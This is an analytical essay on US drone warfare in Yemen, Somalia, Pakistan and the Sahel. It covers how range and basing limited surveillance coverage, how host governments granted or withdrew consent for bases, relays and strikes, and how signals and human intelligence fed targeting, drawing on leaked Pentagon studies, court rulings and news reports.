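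There is a sensible argument for the request. Under its own tactics, the task force needed three orbits on each person it was about to attack, to follow him and anyone he met. Operations in Yemen usually covered at least three areas at once, which would have taken nine orbits. With fewer than three on each target, the task force had to take aircraft away from one target to concentrate on another.

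Flight records show that coverage shifted from the second target area to the main one on the day of a strike or raid. Coverage of the main area rose from about 2.0 orbits on a normal day to 2.5, while coverage of the second fell from 0.85 to 0.4. The analysts called the resulting gaps "blinks". A blink can set the search back by far more than the hours missed, because if the person being tracked moves during it, the search for him has to start again.

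For this reason the analysts wanted commanders to count the orbits delivered instead of the "lines", or aircraft assignments. A line counts the same whether the target is 150 km from the runway or 1,000 km away. They also listed ways to reduce the loss: replace the U-28s with aircraft that could stay up longer, use faster aircraft such as the Reaper, add more aircraft, or open bases closer to the targets. They described opening bases as slow and politically challenging, and the existing bases had little room for more aircraft.

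### Djibouti and Agadez

Djibouti lies between the two target countries, with Somalia to the south-east and Yemen across the Gulf of Aden, so Camp Lemonnier, the main American base there, was an obvious place for drones. The number of Predators rose from three to four in February 2012 and to six that May, when the task force first met its minimum coverage for pursuing one person in Yemen.

Besides the launch and recovery crew and its equipment, a drone base needs a runway, parking space, fuel, safe missile storage and air traffic control. If all 15 daily flights over Yemen had used the same runway, an aircraft would have taken off or landed every 48 minutes, day and night. The U-28s flew so often that the Americans nicknamed them the "Chiclet line", and according to the study, these flights added to the strain on Djiboutian air traffic control. In 2013 the military moved the drones to Chabelley,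 another airstrip in Djibouti. The Intercept attributes the move to overcrowding and a string of crashes.

The equipment alone is expensive. AFSOC (2015), the Air Force's special operations command, prices a set of four Reapers with their sensors, control stations and communications at $64.2 million in 2006 dollars. Since one orbit takes about four aircraft, filling all six of Yemen's approved orbits with Reapers would have cost around $385 million. The orbits would also have needed roughly 900 to 1,200 people, at 150 to 200 each, though many of them could have worked in the United States. Fuel, guards, construction and whatever the host government asked for would have added to the cost.

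Drones based in Djibouti couldn't cover the whole continent. Agadez, in central Niger, is about 3,800 km away, too far for the drone in the worked example to spend any time on station. The United States therefore built another base there, Air Base 201. Surveillance flights had begun by November 1, 2019, according to U.S. Africa Command's *ISR Ops Begin at Nigerien Air Base 201 in Agadez* (2019). Both American and Nigerien aircraft could use the runway, and Niger had agreed to armed and unarmed flights in its airspace. General Jeff Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in Europe and Africa, said the two countries chose Agadez for its "geographic and strategic flexibility". The United States has since lost the use of the base.

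### Longer flights, ships and airships

Giving a drone more endurance seems like the simplest way to do without a nearby base. The drone still loses the same number of hours per 1,000 km, but it starts with more. In Boulding's terms, extra endurance raises the whole line without making it less steep.

The U.S. Air Force's standard Reaper has a published endurance of 27 hours and the extended-range version 34, well above the 14 hours in the study. The difference may come from the weapons and equipment that the task force's Reapers carried. In the best case, a drone with 34 hours of endurance and a speed of 370 km/h could fly from Djibouti and spend about 28 hours over Mogadishu. Two such aircraft could keep up a continuous orbit as long as neither needed repair.

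The same drone could also reach Mogadishu from Sicily, roughly 5,000 km away. It could stay for about seven hours, and keeping one drone overhead around the clock would take seven aircraft and three or four flights a day. That might be worthwhile for an especially important target, but it would be a wasteful way to run a campaign.

Crewed aircraft get around this problem by refuelling in the air. But the tankers need somewhere to take off from too, and the crewed aircraft that flew over Afghanistan still had long transits. *Instantly Basing Locust Swarms* (Burdick, 2016), an Air Force officer's study of how to supply air campaigns, describes refuelling both as a way to base aircraft further back and as one of the causes of gaps in coverage.

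The Pentagon analysts were more interested in ships. The task force already used the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, and the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, off the coast of Somalia. The ScanEagle flies at only about 100 km/h, but its ship could sail to within about 100 km of Mogadishu. By the study's figures, the drone could therefore spend 13 hours of its 15-hour endurance over the city, more than twice as long as the Predator.

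The analysts also estimated how much of northern Africa each kind of aircraft could reach. From land bases, crewed planes with a range of 450 km could reach about 5% of the area, and drones about 25%. Ship-based aircraft with the same 450 km range could reach 35%. The land figures leave out Arba Minch and the airfields in Niger, so they underestimate what was possible with more bases. Distance also limits how long an aircraft can watch a place. A ScanEagle working 450 km from its ship would have only about six hours on station.

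Ships can't get close to everything, either. Agadez, for example, is more than 1,000 km from the sea. A ScanEagle is also too small to replace a Reaper armed with missiles, so someone else has to carry out the strike. The analysts therefore recommended ships as a complement to land bases.

Burdick proposed sending swarms of small drones and their support teams into a region by military transport and commercial supply networks. This could make a base much quicker to set up and leave less to defend. But his basic requirements for a swarm include aircraft "positioned within range of targets", so his plan would replace a permanent forward base with a temporary one.

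Airships were the most radical option. According to CBO's *Recent Development Efforts for Military Airships* (2011), an uncrewed airship might stay up many times longer than an ordinary aircraft and wouldn't need a long runway. A hypothetical airship that flew at 60 km/h for 500 hours would spend only about 33 of those hours travelling to and from a target 1,000 km away. The Air Force and Army had already ordered low-altitude models for Afghanistan.

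Such an airship would also take almost 17 hours to arrive, and it would be just as slow to move to another target. CBO warned that bad weather would be a bigger problem for airships than for other aircraft, that low-flying ones would probably be easier to detect, and that many of the parts needed for weeks of operation without maintenance were still in early development. The military also had little recent experience of maintaining airships or storing the helium to fill them.

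## Permission from the states that host bases, relays and flights

Every airfield that brought American drones within reach of Yemen, Somalia or the Sahel stood in somebody else's country, and so did the relay station at Ramstein. The United States could use these places only while the host governments allowed it. The general term for this is host-nation consent, but it covers four permissions that a government can give or refuse separately:

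- basing: keeping aircraft, ground crews and weapons at an airfield
- overflight: flying through a state's airspace
- relay: passing control signals and video through equipment on its soil
- strike: attacking people on its territory

A drone strike in Yemen could depend on three governments. Djibouti hosted the airfield, Germany hosted the relay, and Yemen's government consented to the attack. A drone can reach Yemen from Djibouti over the sea, so no other state had to open its airspace.

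Permission to keep a drone base in a country can be useless without permission to fly there. After officers overthrew Niger's elected president on July 26, 2023, the new rulers closed the country's airspace. The United States still had about 1,100 troops in Niger and held Air Base 201 at Agadez, which had cost $110 million to build. But on August 1, Schogol (2023) reported in *The US can't use its $110 million drone base in Niger* that no American drone could fly from the base.

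### Open, secret and tolerated consent

Governments also differ in how openly they consent. Niger had agreed publicly to armed and unarmed flights. Yemen consented to American strikes openly enough for two German courts to accept, in the rulings that Rešlová compiled, that the strikes didn't breach the ban on force between states.

Pakistan preferred secrecy. Americans began running Shamsi, an isolated airfield in Balochistan province, in late 2001. On paper Pakistan leased it to Abu Dhabi, and according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *CIA drones quit one Pakistan site* (2011), this let Pakistan deny for years that any Americans were there. Pakistan's army also dealt privately with Washington about airspace. A secret US cable from March 2008 records that Admiral Mike Mullen, the top American officer, asked Pakistan's army chief to approve a third restricted zone over the tribal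 areas along the Afghan border. These zones keep other aircraft away from the drones.

By 2012 the arrangement had become much vaguer. Fox News' *Obama administration charts delicate legal path defending controversial drone program*, which carries the opening of a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that the CIA faxed a general in Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, about once a month to outline the areas where it intended to strike. The Pakistanis didn't reply, but they went on clearing other aircraft out of those areas. American officials took the silence and the cleared airspace together as tacit consent. State Department lawyers thought this was close to the edge of what could count as permission, although they still believed the programme was legal.

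Pakistan's Foreign Ministry flatly denied that the country's silence meant consent. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pakistan 'categorically rejects' claim that it tacitly allows US drone strikes* (2012) gives another explanation for the cleared airspace. It quotes a Western defence analyst with links to the Pakistani military, who said that Pakistani pilots knew they would be in danger if they entered the zones, so their commanders were probably just turning a blind eye. Former president Pervez Musharraf said that Pakistan's air force couldn't take on the American-led coalition anyway. On this account, the silence showed weakness rather than agreement. The foreign minister, Hina Rabbani Khar, was more ambivalent. She said that Pakistan might not disagree with the aim of killing terrorists, but that unilateral strikes were illegal.

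An arrangement like this is convenient because neither government has to defend it in public, but it leaves unclear what would count as a refusal. If the state flying the drones takes unanswered faxes as consent and discounts public protests, the host has to do something more drastic to make its refusal clear.

### Pakistan closes Shamsi

Relations between Pakistan and the United States had been bad since May 2011, when American commandos killed Osama bin Laden near Islamabad without warning the Pakistani authorities. Pakistani officials began threatening to evict the Americans from the Shamsi air base. To placate them, the United States limited drone flights from the base to surveillance, according to *US leaving drone base won't have big impact on air war* (Aziz, 2011).

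On November 26, 2011, NATO aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers near the Afghan border. The Associated Press (2011) reported that Pakistan then closed its border crossings to NATO supplies and gave the United States 15 days to leave the Shamsi airbase. The last Americans left on December 11, the deadline, after 21 cargo flights. Dawn's *US personnel vacate Shamsi airbase* (2011) reports that the drones, the equipment and 71 soldiers went to Afghanistan.

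The United States seems to have lost little by this. A Pakistani military source told Aziz that Shamsi was mostly for maintenance and refuelling, and that most operations started across the border. The Associated Press described an even smaller role, servicing only drones that had run into mechanical trouble or bad weather. These accounts may understate what the base did, since the Bureau says Predators and Reapers had operated from it for many years. But strikes continued until November 17, by which time flights from Shamsi were apparently already limited to surveillance, so the armed drones were presumably taking off elsewhere.

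Afghan airfields were also almost certainly closer to the targets than Shamsi was. Shamsi is 320 km south-west of the city of Quetta, and the tribal areas lie to the north-east along the Afghan border. One Pakistani source told the Bureau that the United States would keep access to at least five other military sites in Pakistan, including Shahbaz air base, where armed CIA drones had operated for some years. He said the United States had to give up Shamsi because it was the public face of the drone campaign.

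The strikes nevertheless stopped. American officials told the Long War Journal, a website that tracks the campaign, that another attack might permanently damage relations with Pakistan, though they would still strike if an extremely valuable target appeared. In early January 2012 the CIA asked Pakistan's permission for a strike in North Waziristan. Pakistan refused and the CIA cancelled it, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pakistan*, a log of the year's strikes. On January 10 the CIA attacked a house near Miranshah, ending a 55-day pause. Shortly before the attack, senior American officials, including Vice President Joe Biden, had told the Pakistanis that the campaign would resume. A Pakistani security source called the Miranshah strike a joint operation.

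So Pakistan's anger stopped the strikes for longer than the loss of an airfield could have done. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ends longest lull in drone strikes over Pakistan* cites a *New York Times* report in which diplomats and analysts thought the pause had let militants move more freely and settle their feuds. That is plausible, but a few weeks is a short time to judge by, and the feuding groups had other reasons to make peace. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New rules in play as CIA drones return to Pakistan skies* (2012) lists comparable gaps of 57 and 59 days in late 2007 and 2008.

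Pakistan had less success in stopping the campaign for good, though it could apparently get a pause when Washington saw some point in one. The CIA carried out 50 strikes in 2012. One in March killed two commanders of a Taliban faction that had kept a six-year ceasefire with Pakistan's forces in Waziristan, so Pakistan is unlikely to have approved it. Another came later that month, after a parliamentary committee had called for an end to all strikes. But when the government asked for a halt during peace talks with the Pakistani Taliban, the CIA didn't strike from Christmas Day 2013 until June 2014. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *CIA drone strikes resume in Pakistan after five-month pause* (2014), the strikes resumed within days of a Taliban attack that ended any hope for the talks.

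Moving the drones to Afghanistan removed the need for Pakistan's permission to base them, but they still had to enter Pakistani airspace and kill people on Pakistani soil. Pakistan could also threaten interests that mattered more to Washington than drones. Prime Minister Yusuf Raza Gilani said he might close the country's airspace to the United States. In late 2007, up to 150 coalition aircraft a day had been using a corridor over Pakistan.

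### Niger and the gap in surveillance

The United States had no such ready alternative in Niger. In March 2024, eight months after the coup, the military rulers scrapped the cooperation pact with Washington. They then ordered nearly 1,000 American personnel to leave by September 15. The US military began closing its two bases in May. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Closes Last Drone Base in Niger* reports that the last transport aircraft left Air Base 101, near the capital, on July 8, and that the Pentagon announced its withdrawal from Air Base 201 on August 5. Most of the troops from Air Base 101 went to Europe at first, and the rest to West African countries.

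The US withdrawal from Niger was orderly and ahead of schedule, but the monitoring that the bases had supported was harder to relocate. Even before the Americans had left, a US official told Reuters that their ability to monitor the threat had been "degraded because of the loss of Agadez", according to The African Mirror's *With Niger exit, US intelligence dims on growing West Africa insurgencies*. General Michael Langley, then head of the US military's Africa Command (AFRICOM), later said that the withdrawal had reduced the command's ability to follow terrorist attacks closely, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Concerns over terrorism resurgence amid U.S. AFRICOM's exit*.

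In January 2026, about 16 months after the exit, a senior AFRICOM official said that the command still hadn't fully replaced this surveillance. Breaking Defense's *'No decision' yet on AFRICOM's future, as terror groups become 'more cohesive'* (2026) quotes the official as saying that the command had some surveillance assets in West Africa and wanted them to be "a little more persistent". Many others had been sent home because there was nowhere nearby to base them.

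That May, Langley's successor, General Dagvin Anderson, told the Senate that coups and strained relations had "dramatically diminished" American access, basing and overflight in Africa over five years (Anderson 2026, *Statement by General Dagvin R.M. Anderson*). He compared two kidnappings. In 2020, with assured access, surveillance and overflight, American forces rescued Philip Walton within 96 hours, but an American missionary pilot kidnapped in Niger in 2025 was still missing when Anderson made his statement. Speaking to the House, he called the result an "intelligence black hole" and blamed a 75% cut in the command's regional presence over ten years and the withdrawal of allies (Fox News, *US commander warns Africa becoming 'Putin's purse' amid intelligence 'black hole'*).

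Anderson had an interest in describing the gap as large, because he was asking Congress for resources and the Pentagon had been considering merging his command into a bigger one. Comparing two kidnappings is also weak evidence, since one hostage may be much harder to find than another. The 75% figure covers a decade in which much else changed, so it can't isolate the effect of losing Agadez. Still, officials under two presidents had been describing the same loss since before the exit was complete, and admitting what it can't see makes a military command look bad. The surveillance gap is probably real, but nobody has published a figure for it.

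AFRICOM tried to compensate by working more closely with other governments in the region. Its arrangements with Nigeria, Morocco and Tunisia ranged from support for training schools to coordinated strikes inside Nigeria on militants linked to the Islamic State in December 2025. In May 2026, a strike ordered by President Trump killed al-Minuki, the Islamic State's second-in-command. The United States and Nigeria then carried out strikes at Metele and reported at least 20 militants dead, according to Army Times' *ISIS leader killed in Africa as US commander raises force reduction concerns* (2026). It's unclear whether drones took part.

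These operations suggest that a cooperative government can make up for part of a lost base. With Nigeria's agreement, the United States could kill a particular man without an airfield in Niger. Monitoring armed groups across the Sahel is a different task. Shortly before the strike on al-Minuki, senators asked Anderson whether his command could disrupt the threats there, and he answered that this was "very difficult for us to ascertain", according to Air Force Times' *ISIS leader killed in Africa as US commander raises force reduction concerns* (2026). He also told the Senate that sharing more information with Nigeria and its neighbours wouldn't be enough to close the gaps.

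A drone base in northern Nigeria would be right beside Niger, but Nigeria can't grant permission to fly over Niger, Mali or Burkina Faso, all of which have military governments. This may be one reason Washington has started talking to them again. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Dubious Turn in the Sahel* (2026), AFRICOM's deputy commander hinted in December 2025 at "targeted, limited intelligence sharing" with the three states.

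### The Ramstein cases

Germany has never expelled the Americans from Ramstein, but a Yemeni family has gone to court to restrict how they use the base. In 2012 an American drone strike killed Salem and Waleed bin Ali Jaber in the Yemeni province of Hadramawt. Their relatives sued the German government in Cologne in 2014 to make it stop the use of Ramstein for unlawful strikes. They had little hope of help from American judges, who later refused to examine whether the attack was legal, calling it a political question.

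In March 2019 the Higher Administrative Court in Münster partly agreed with the plaintiffs. The judges accepted that armed drones are lawful weapons and that Yemen had consented to their use, but they had doubts about the choice of targets. In an armed conflict of this kind, a state may attack people with a continuous combat function in an armed group, but it may attack civilians only while they directly take part in the fighting. American officials spoke of one potentially global conflict with al-Qaeda and its associates, and the judges saw no sign that the Americans distinguished carefully enough between the group's fighters and its other supporters.

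The judges ruled that Germany had to satisfy itself that the general practice was lawful and, if necessary, work towards compliance. They left the choice of means to the government and refused to order a ban on the use of Ramstein, so even this ruling, the plaintiffs' best result in any court, would have let the relay keep running.

In November 2020 the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig reversed the Münster court's decision. It held that equipment that only relays data doesn't tie a strike closely enough to Germany. Part of the decision-making would have to take place in Germany, for example if people at Ramstein evaluated information for the attacks. The Leipzig court also required concrete grounds to expect further violations, whereas the Münster court had required only that they be possible. It also allowed the government to choose between defensible readings of international law.

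The Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig thought the German government had done enough. The government had been consulting Washington about drones since at least 2016 and had been assured that the United States neither launched nor controlled counterterrorism drones from Ramstein. Because the pilots are in the United States, that assurance can be true even if every command they send goes through the base.

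Two of the relatives took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which dismissed their complaint on July 15, 2025. But the judges held that Germany has a general mandate to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law in cases that involve foreign countries. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026), a case note in a German law journal, explains how this mandate can become a concrete duty to protect. The duty requires both a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025).

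The strikes in Yemen didn't meet this test. DW's *US drone war* (2025) reports that the court thought the Americans took sufficient account of civilians. The legal scholar Paulina Starski objected that attackers who don't know exactly who someone is must treat that person as a civilian. Her objection applies especially to signature strikes.

The German news site osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* says the judges did not decide whether Germany bore constitutional responsibility, because the lower courts' findings showed no serious risk of systematic violations. If that is right, they didn't endorse the Leipzig court's view that a relay alone is too weak a connection, and a future plaintiff with better evidence of a pattern of unlawful strikes might get further.

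Even a victory of this kind might not achieve much. In February 2026 the same court dismissed a complaint by a Palestinian in Gaza about German arms exports to Israel. According to ECCHR's *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses constitutional complaint against arms exports to Israel* (2026), the judges again recognised a duty to protect, but said it generally gives an individual no right to a specific action by the state. ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin that supported the Yemeni plaintiffs, regards both decisions as setbacks.

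After 11 years of litigation, the future of the relay at Ramstein depends much more on the German government than on German judges. The Leipzig court noted that the government didn't have to consider ending the treaty under which the Americans use the base. The government could presumably choose to end it, but a court is unlikely to force it to.

### Spain and Britain in the Iran war

European governments had a more direct say in 2026, when the United States went to war with Iran. Spain refused to let American forces use the bases at Rota and Morón for the war and closed its airspace to aircraft involved in it. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called the war illegal. The Aviationist (2026) reports that many American refuelling aircraft left the Spanish bases in early March. Spain still allowed flights unrelated to the war and kept its airspace open to aircraft in an emergency.

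The United States had reportedly considered stationing bombers at Morón but sent B-52s and B-1Bs to RAF Fairford in England instead. Britain had at first refused the use of its bases as well, but it partly reversed that decision. Flying from Fairford added many hours to each flight, because the bombers had to cross France or fly around Spain and Portugal over the Atlantic. Portugal kept its airfield in the Azores open to American aircraft in transit.

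Some routes needed no permission. B-2 bombers flew to Iran directly from Missouri and passed through the Strait of Gibraltar, where international law gives aircraft a right of passage that Spain can't refuse. Spanish air traffic controllers had to help guide them through.

Two close allies refused permission for a war they disagreed with, and the bombing continued. This is good evidence that a host can refuse one purpose and allow others, and that a rich military with many bases can keep fighting despite a refusal, but it is much weaker evidence about drones. Spain is more than 4,000 km from Iran, a wasteful distance to fly even an extended-range Reaper. The Reapers that the United States lost in this war almost certainly flew from countries much closer to Iran, so Spain's decision probably made little difference to them.

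A similar refusal would also have hampered drones more than bombers. A bomber can fly from Missouri because tankers refuel it on the way, and it only has to be over the target long enough to drop its weapons. A Reaper has to make the whole trip on its own fuel and is meant to stay over the target for hours, so a base in England could not have replaced bases near Iran if Iran's neighbours had refused.

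### Can hosts veto a drone campaign?

These cases can be read as showing that hosts hold a veto over remote warfare, or that a rich power can usually find a different host if it pays. The first reading fits better when fewer governments could give the same permission.

Many places could host a relay, and the Air Force had already planned a second station in Italy. Fewer could host the airfield. With the 20-hour endurance and 300 km/h speed used earlier, a drone that has to spend at least half of its flight over the target can be based at most 1,500 km away. Afghanistan, where the United States already had airfields and an army, was within that distance of Pakistan's tribal areas. In the Sahel, the states within range include several whose governments fell to coups within a few years of each other. The second reading is weaker there, because it works best if hosts refuse independently, and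 the military rulers of Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso are allies who all fell out with the West.

Only a country's own government can consent to strikes on its territory. Pakistan had this power but still couldn't end the campaign, because it couldn't or wouldn't shoot the drones down. It could make each strike politically harder, though, and this held the CIA back for weeks in 2011 and for months in 2014.

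Securing a new host also involves political compromises as well as money. The United States had spent over $100 million on its base in Niger, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken described a partnership worth hundreds of millions more. But he also said that this support depended on restoring constitutional order, which the new rulers were unlikely to do. Fewer conditions might have saved the base, but Washington would then have been tolerating a coup. Kenya shares the cost of hosting, having contributed nearly $60 million to a larger runway at Manda Bay, which its own forces will use against al-Shabaab.

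But expulsions are an incomplete record of refusal. They leave out governments that would have refused from the start and those the United States never asked because it expected a refusal or a leak. The planners hunting bin Laden in 2000 faced this problem in Central Asia.

The second reading fits Shamsi and Spain quite well. In both cases the United States had other bases it could start using within days or weeks, because it had spent years making agreements with other hosts. The Afghan airfields that made Shamsi dispensable depended on a friendly government in Kabul, which fell in 2021.

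## How people on the ground and intercepted phones led to targets

Even when a friendly government supplies an airfield and opens its airspace, a drone crew still has to know whom to follow. That information came largely from signals intelligence and from human intelligence, which is gathered from informants, agents, detainees and the intelligence services of partner governments.

The US military calls the process of hunting someone "find, fix, finish", which means locating him, keeping track of him while confirming who he is, and capturing or killing him. In Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders added two more steps, "exploit" and "analyse", in which they used prisoners, documents and phones from one operation to find the next target.

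### The hunt for Objective Rhodes

The Pentagon study of operations in Yemen and Somalia includes a timeline for a man the Americans called Objective Rhodes. The slides published by The Intercept also give his name as Anjaf. The timeline of his role in al-Qaeda starts in January 2009, when Yemen's National Security Bureau, a partner intelligence service, judged that he was another target's trusted deputy and was responsible for transporting extremists. Aircraft could not have supplied that information.

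By March 2009 he was on a list of the eight main facilitators of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch. In September 2010 the Yemeni government judged that he and his superior were preparing a car bomb to use against unspecified American interests.

The task force still couldn't attack him on its own authority. Yemen was outside the official war zones, so the president had to approve each target under the law that Congress passed after September 11, 2001. To get approval, the task force prepared a file on the person, nicknamed a "baseball card", and a plan for the operation. Pentagon lawyers ruled in 2010 that Rhodes qualified. Of 24 plans whose progress the analysts could measure, the government had approved ten, rejected four and was still considering ten. Approval took 79 days on average, but one very slow case raised the average, and more than half of the approved plans got through within 36 days.

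Approval to kill a man didn't tell anyone where he was. The task force also needed "near certainty" that it had the right person, and little risk to bystanders. Its first strike on Rhodes, on April 23, 2012, killed two people and wounded two others, one of whom was Rhodes himself. The second came on July 3:

- At 7:13, the Americans matched his voice several times and located him at a site they were already watching.
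- At 8:25, an aircraft began following a vehicle.
- At 9:08, they connected Rhodes to the vehicle and declared near certainty.
- At 12:51, they struck.
- At 13:01, an aircraft was still watching the scene.
- At 15:00, they recorded his burial nearby.

The crew probably waited almost four hours after identifying him because they needed the vehicle to be away from other people. In Yemen and Somalia, striking a house usually carried too high a risk of killing others inside, so the drone watched for the target to leave. In Afghanistan, by contrast, a drone often watched a house to make sure the target stayed there until a raiding party arrived.

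Crews sometimes saw signs of a target before they had a voice match. On January 21, 2012, a crew in Somalia was looking for a man called Objective Peckham. A white SUV arrived at a site connected with him at 3:59, and about an hour later the crew saw an adult with heavy strides and a slight limp. They began following a vehicle at 8:11 and got a signals match at 10:39, and a strike then killed him. An attempt the previous June had failed because of problems with approvals, naval command and an aircraft. Nine days before his death, the Americans had followed him in a vehicle without striking.

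After a strike, the crew has to establish whom it hit. According to The Intercept, a British document describes drones hovering over the scene to film it and to check whether the target's phone had gone dead. A dead phone is weak evidence that the target died, since somebody else may have been carrying it when the missile hit. A burial is stronger evidence if the crew or an informant knows who was buried.

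This check also focuses on the intended target. The Intercept reported that other documents from Afghanistan show officials labelled unidentified people killed in a strike as enemies, even if they weren't the intended targets, so an official count of dead enemies can't show how often the intelligence was wrong.

### What each source can establish

A camera can't supply a name, and the other sources have gaps of their own:

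| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted call or message | which numbers are in contact, and what people said | whether they meant it, and often who they are |
| Phone location | where the device is | who is carrying it |
| Voice match | that a known speaker is on the line, if the reference recording is reliable | where he goes after the call |
| Informant or partner service | names, family ties, who lives in a house | whether the source is honest or mistaken |
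| Captured documents and detainees | names, numbers and addresses from inside the group | whether they are still current, or true |
| Video | movements, vehicles, clothing, gait, people nearby | names and roles |

In Yemen and Somalia, operators usually used a phone's location to narrow the search area, then switched to video. One way to locate a transmitter is to measure the direction of its signal from two points on the aircraft's path and see where the lines cross. At 10 km, an error of one degree moves a line by about 175 metres. That accuracy may be enough to pick out a lone vehicle in open desert, but in a town an error that size could cover dozens of houses.

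Michael Flynn, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, told The Intercept that signals are easy to fake and that human sources have to confirm them. Someone has to check that the person is really there, he said, "because what you really intercepted was the phone."

Errors build up when an identification depends on several things being true. Suppose the number must belong to the target, he must be carrying the phone today, and the crew must follow the right person when several people leave the house. If each has a 95% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the crew would be following the wrong person about one time in seven. A live voice match helps a lot because it checks the first two conditions together. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

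### Where the leads came from in Yemen and Somalia

In a rare breakdown of sources, the 2013 study's analysts counted the references in the task force's target files for 2012 and found that 57% were to signals intelligence, often from foreign partners. Almost all the rest were to human intelligence, mostly from CIA sources.

Signals weren't necessarily responsible for 57% of what the Americans knew. A file might have one informant's report that names a man and ten intercepts about his travel, and the intercepts would count for more in that figure. Signals from a partner weren't necessarily collected remotely, either. A foreign service may have got them through its own country's phone companies or through people near the target.

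Signals were even more important for locating the most wanted people. About two-thirds of finds began with them, and most finds relied on a single source. Video contributed to two-thirds of fixes, usually together with signals, and to every finish. This fits the sequence in the Rhodes case, where signals were used to point the camera at a place and video was used to follow the person until the strike.

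Most failures between find and fix happened because the task force couldn't confirm who the person was. Once it had fixed someone, it could still lose the near certainty it needed or judge that an attack would endanger too many other people. Bad weather, faulty sensors and the target's precautions contributed.

Better cameras seem to have helped. The analysts looked at 28 attempts to fix a target:

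| | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| High-definition video | 5 | 2 |
| Possibly or probably high-definition | 3 | 0 |
| No high-definition video | 3 | 15 |

Five of seven attempts with high-definition video succeeded, compared with three of 18 without it. In the two failures with high-definition video, clouds and the need to watch a house where the target was staying probably made the camera less useful. The numbers are small, though, and commanders may have sent their best aircraft after the people they already knew most about, which would exaggerate the camera's contribution.

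### Why killing slowed the next search

About three-quarters of completed operations in the region were strikes, so Americans could rarely question the target or collect his papers and phone. In Iraq and Afghanistan, such material had supplied most of the phone numbers, locations and names for new targets, and the military often acted on it within days. In Yemen and Somalia, analysts had to piece together reports from other agencies and governments, which the study describes as less timely and less focused.

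A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each operation yields enough information for an average of *r* further operations. If *r* is below 1, a single initial lead will eventually produce

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

operations in total. With *r* = 0.8 that is five operations, and with *r* = 0.2 it is only 1.25. A campaign of raids can therefore run for quite a while on the material it captures, whereas a campaign of strikes needs a steady supply of new leads from outside. Again the values are invented, but they illustrate why the analysts blamed the slow pace mainly on the missing material.

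In Afghanistan in 2008, it took a median of 11 days to act on a phone associated with a target. Targeting was much slower in Yemen and Somalia, where the early intelligence work on a person took a median of 4.8 years, approval another 1.2 months, and the final tracking 7.2 months. Of 14 people on the approved list at the start of 2012, 11 were still on it at the end of the study period.

These figures don't isolate the effect of killing instead of capturing. The Afghan time period started with a phone, while the other started much earlier, with a person. Targets in Yemen and Somalia were also more senior and more careful about security, and the rules for attacking them were stricter. But like the analysts, General Joseph Votel, then the head of US Special Operations Command, valued captures. He said in July 2015 that his forces learned far more from capturing a person or material than from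 killing someone.

### The case for collecting more from a distance

The study also contains evidence that outsiders can gather a good deal of intelligence without people on the ground. The analysts found that remote interception and operations against computer networks could often supply identifying information, and that network operations helped find and fix some targets. They recommended expanding both kinds of collection "to make up for lack of access on the ground."

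This recommendation is quite plausible, because most finds began with signals. In a country with a good phone network, an eavesdropper has plenty to intercept, and a computer can reveal names and plans that a drone's camera can't. This was also the recommendation that best suited a government that didn't want to send troops.

But signals were scarce where the Americans had few people. According to The Intercept, the military had about 8,900 cellphone data reports a month in Afghanistan, compared with 160 in Somalia and 50 in Yemen. Differences in phone use could explain part of this gap, but the Americans also had a large army in Afghanistan, and the study notes that operating outside a war zone limited how far they could penetrate communications networks.

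One of the slides also weakens the case that more signals would have sped up the development of targets. In Afghanistan in 2008, aircraft had stopped locating phones in the evenings because they were needed to film raids. The analysts looked for a similar shortage in Yemen and found that phone locations and vehicle tracking rose and fell together. They concluded that a lack of signals locations couldn't explain the delays in developing targets there. This doesn't mean that there were enough signals overall, but it's hard to reconcile with treating more interception as the main remedy.

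Besides remote collection, the analysts wanted small teams of special forces advisers to help local forces capture people, so that prisoners and documents would again lead to new targets. The Pentagon also wanted money for eavesdropping equipment, which is some reason to discount its enthusiasm for eavesdropping.

### Informants, partner services and a double agent

Human sources can supply information that signals and video lack, but they have their own aims. A paid informant has a reason to produce names, even wrong ones, and may want to get rid of a rival. Technical surveillance can check only some of his claims. For example, it can confirm that armed men visit a house, but not whether their host is an al-Qaeda commander, a relative or a landlord.

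Partner governments create the same problem on a larger scale. John Abizaid, a retired general, and Rosa Brooks, a former Defense Department official, asked in a 2014 report how the United States could be sure a host government wasn't using it to kill domestic opponents. In 2011 American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had killed a local governor in Yemen because Yemeni officials hadn't mentioned he was at a gathering of al-Qaeda figures. "We think we got played," one said. The story shows that the Americans couldn't tell what their partner had left out, but Yemen's government disputed it, so it doesn't prove deliberate deception.

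The worst case for the CIA was the attack at Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. Jordan's intelligence service had recruited a Jordanian doctor, Humam al-Balawi, and sent him to Pakistan's tribal areas to get close to al-Qaeda. He claimed to have information that could lead to Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy. On December 30, 2009, he came to a CIA base near Khost to meet his handlers. Nobody searched him before he entered, and he blew himself up, killing seven CIA staff and contractors, along with the Jordanian officer who handled him and an Afghan driver. A CIA review later found that a Jordanian officer had warned an American colleague about Balawi weeks earlier, who had not passed the warning on.

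Khost shows how the danger in drone warfare could shift from pilots to intelligence officers. A drone's crew could stay in Nevada, but the CIA wanted to question a promising agent in person, so it needed a base he could reach and had to let him inside.

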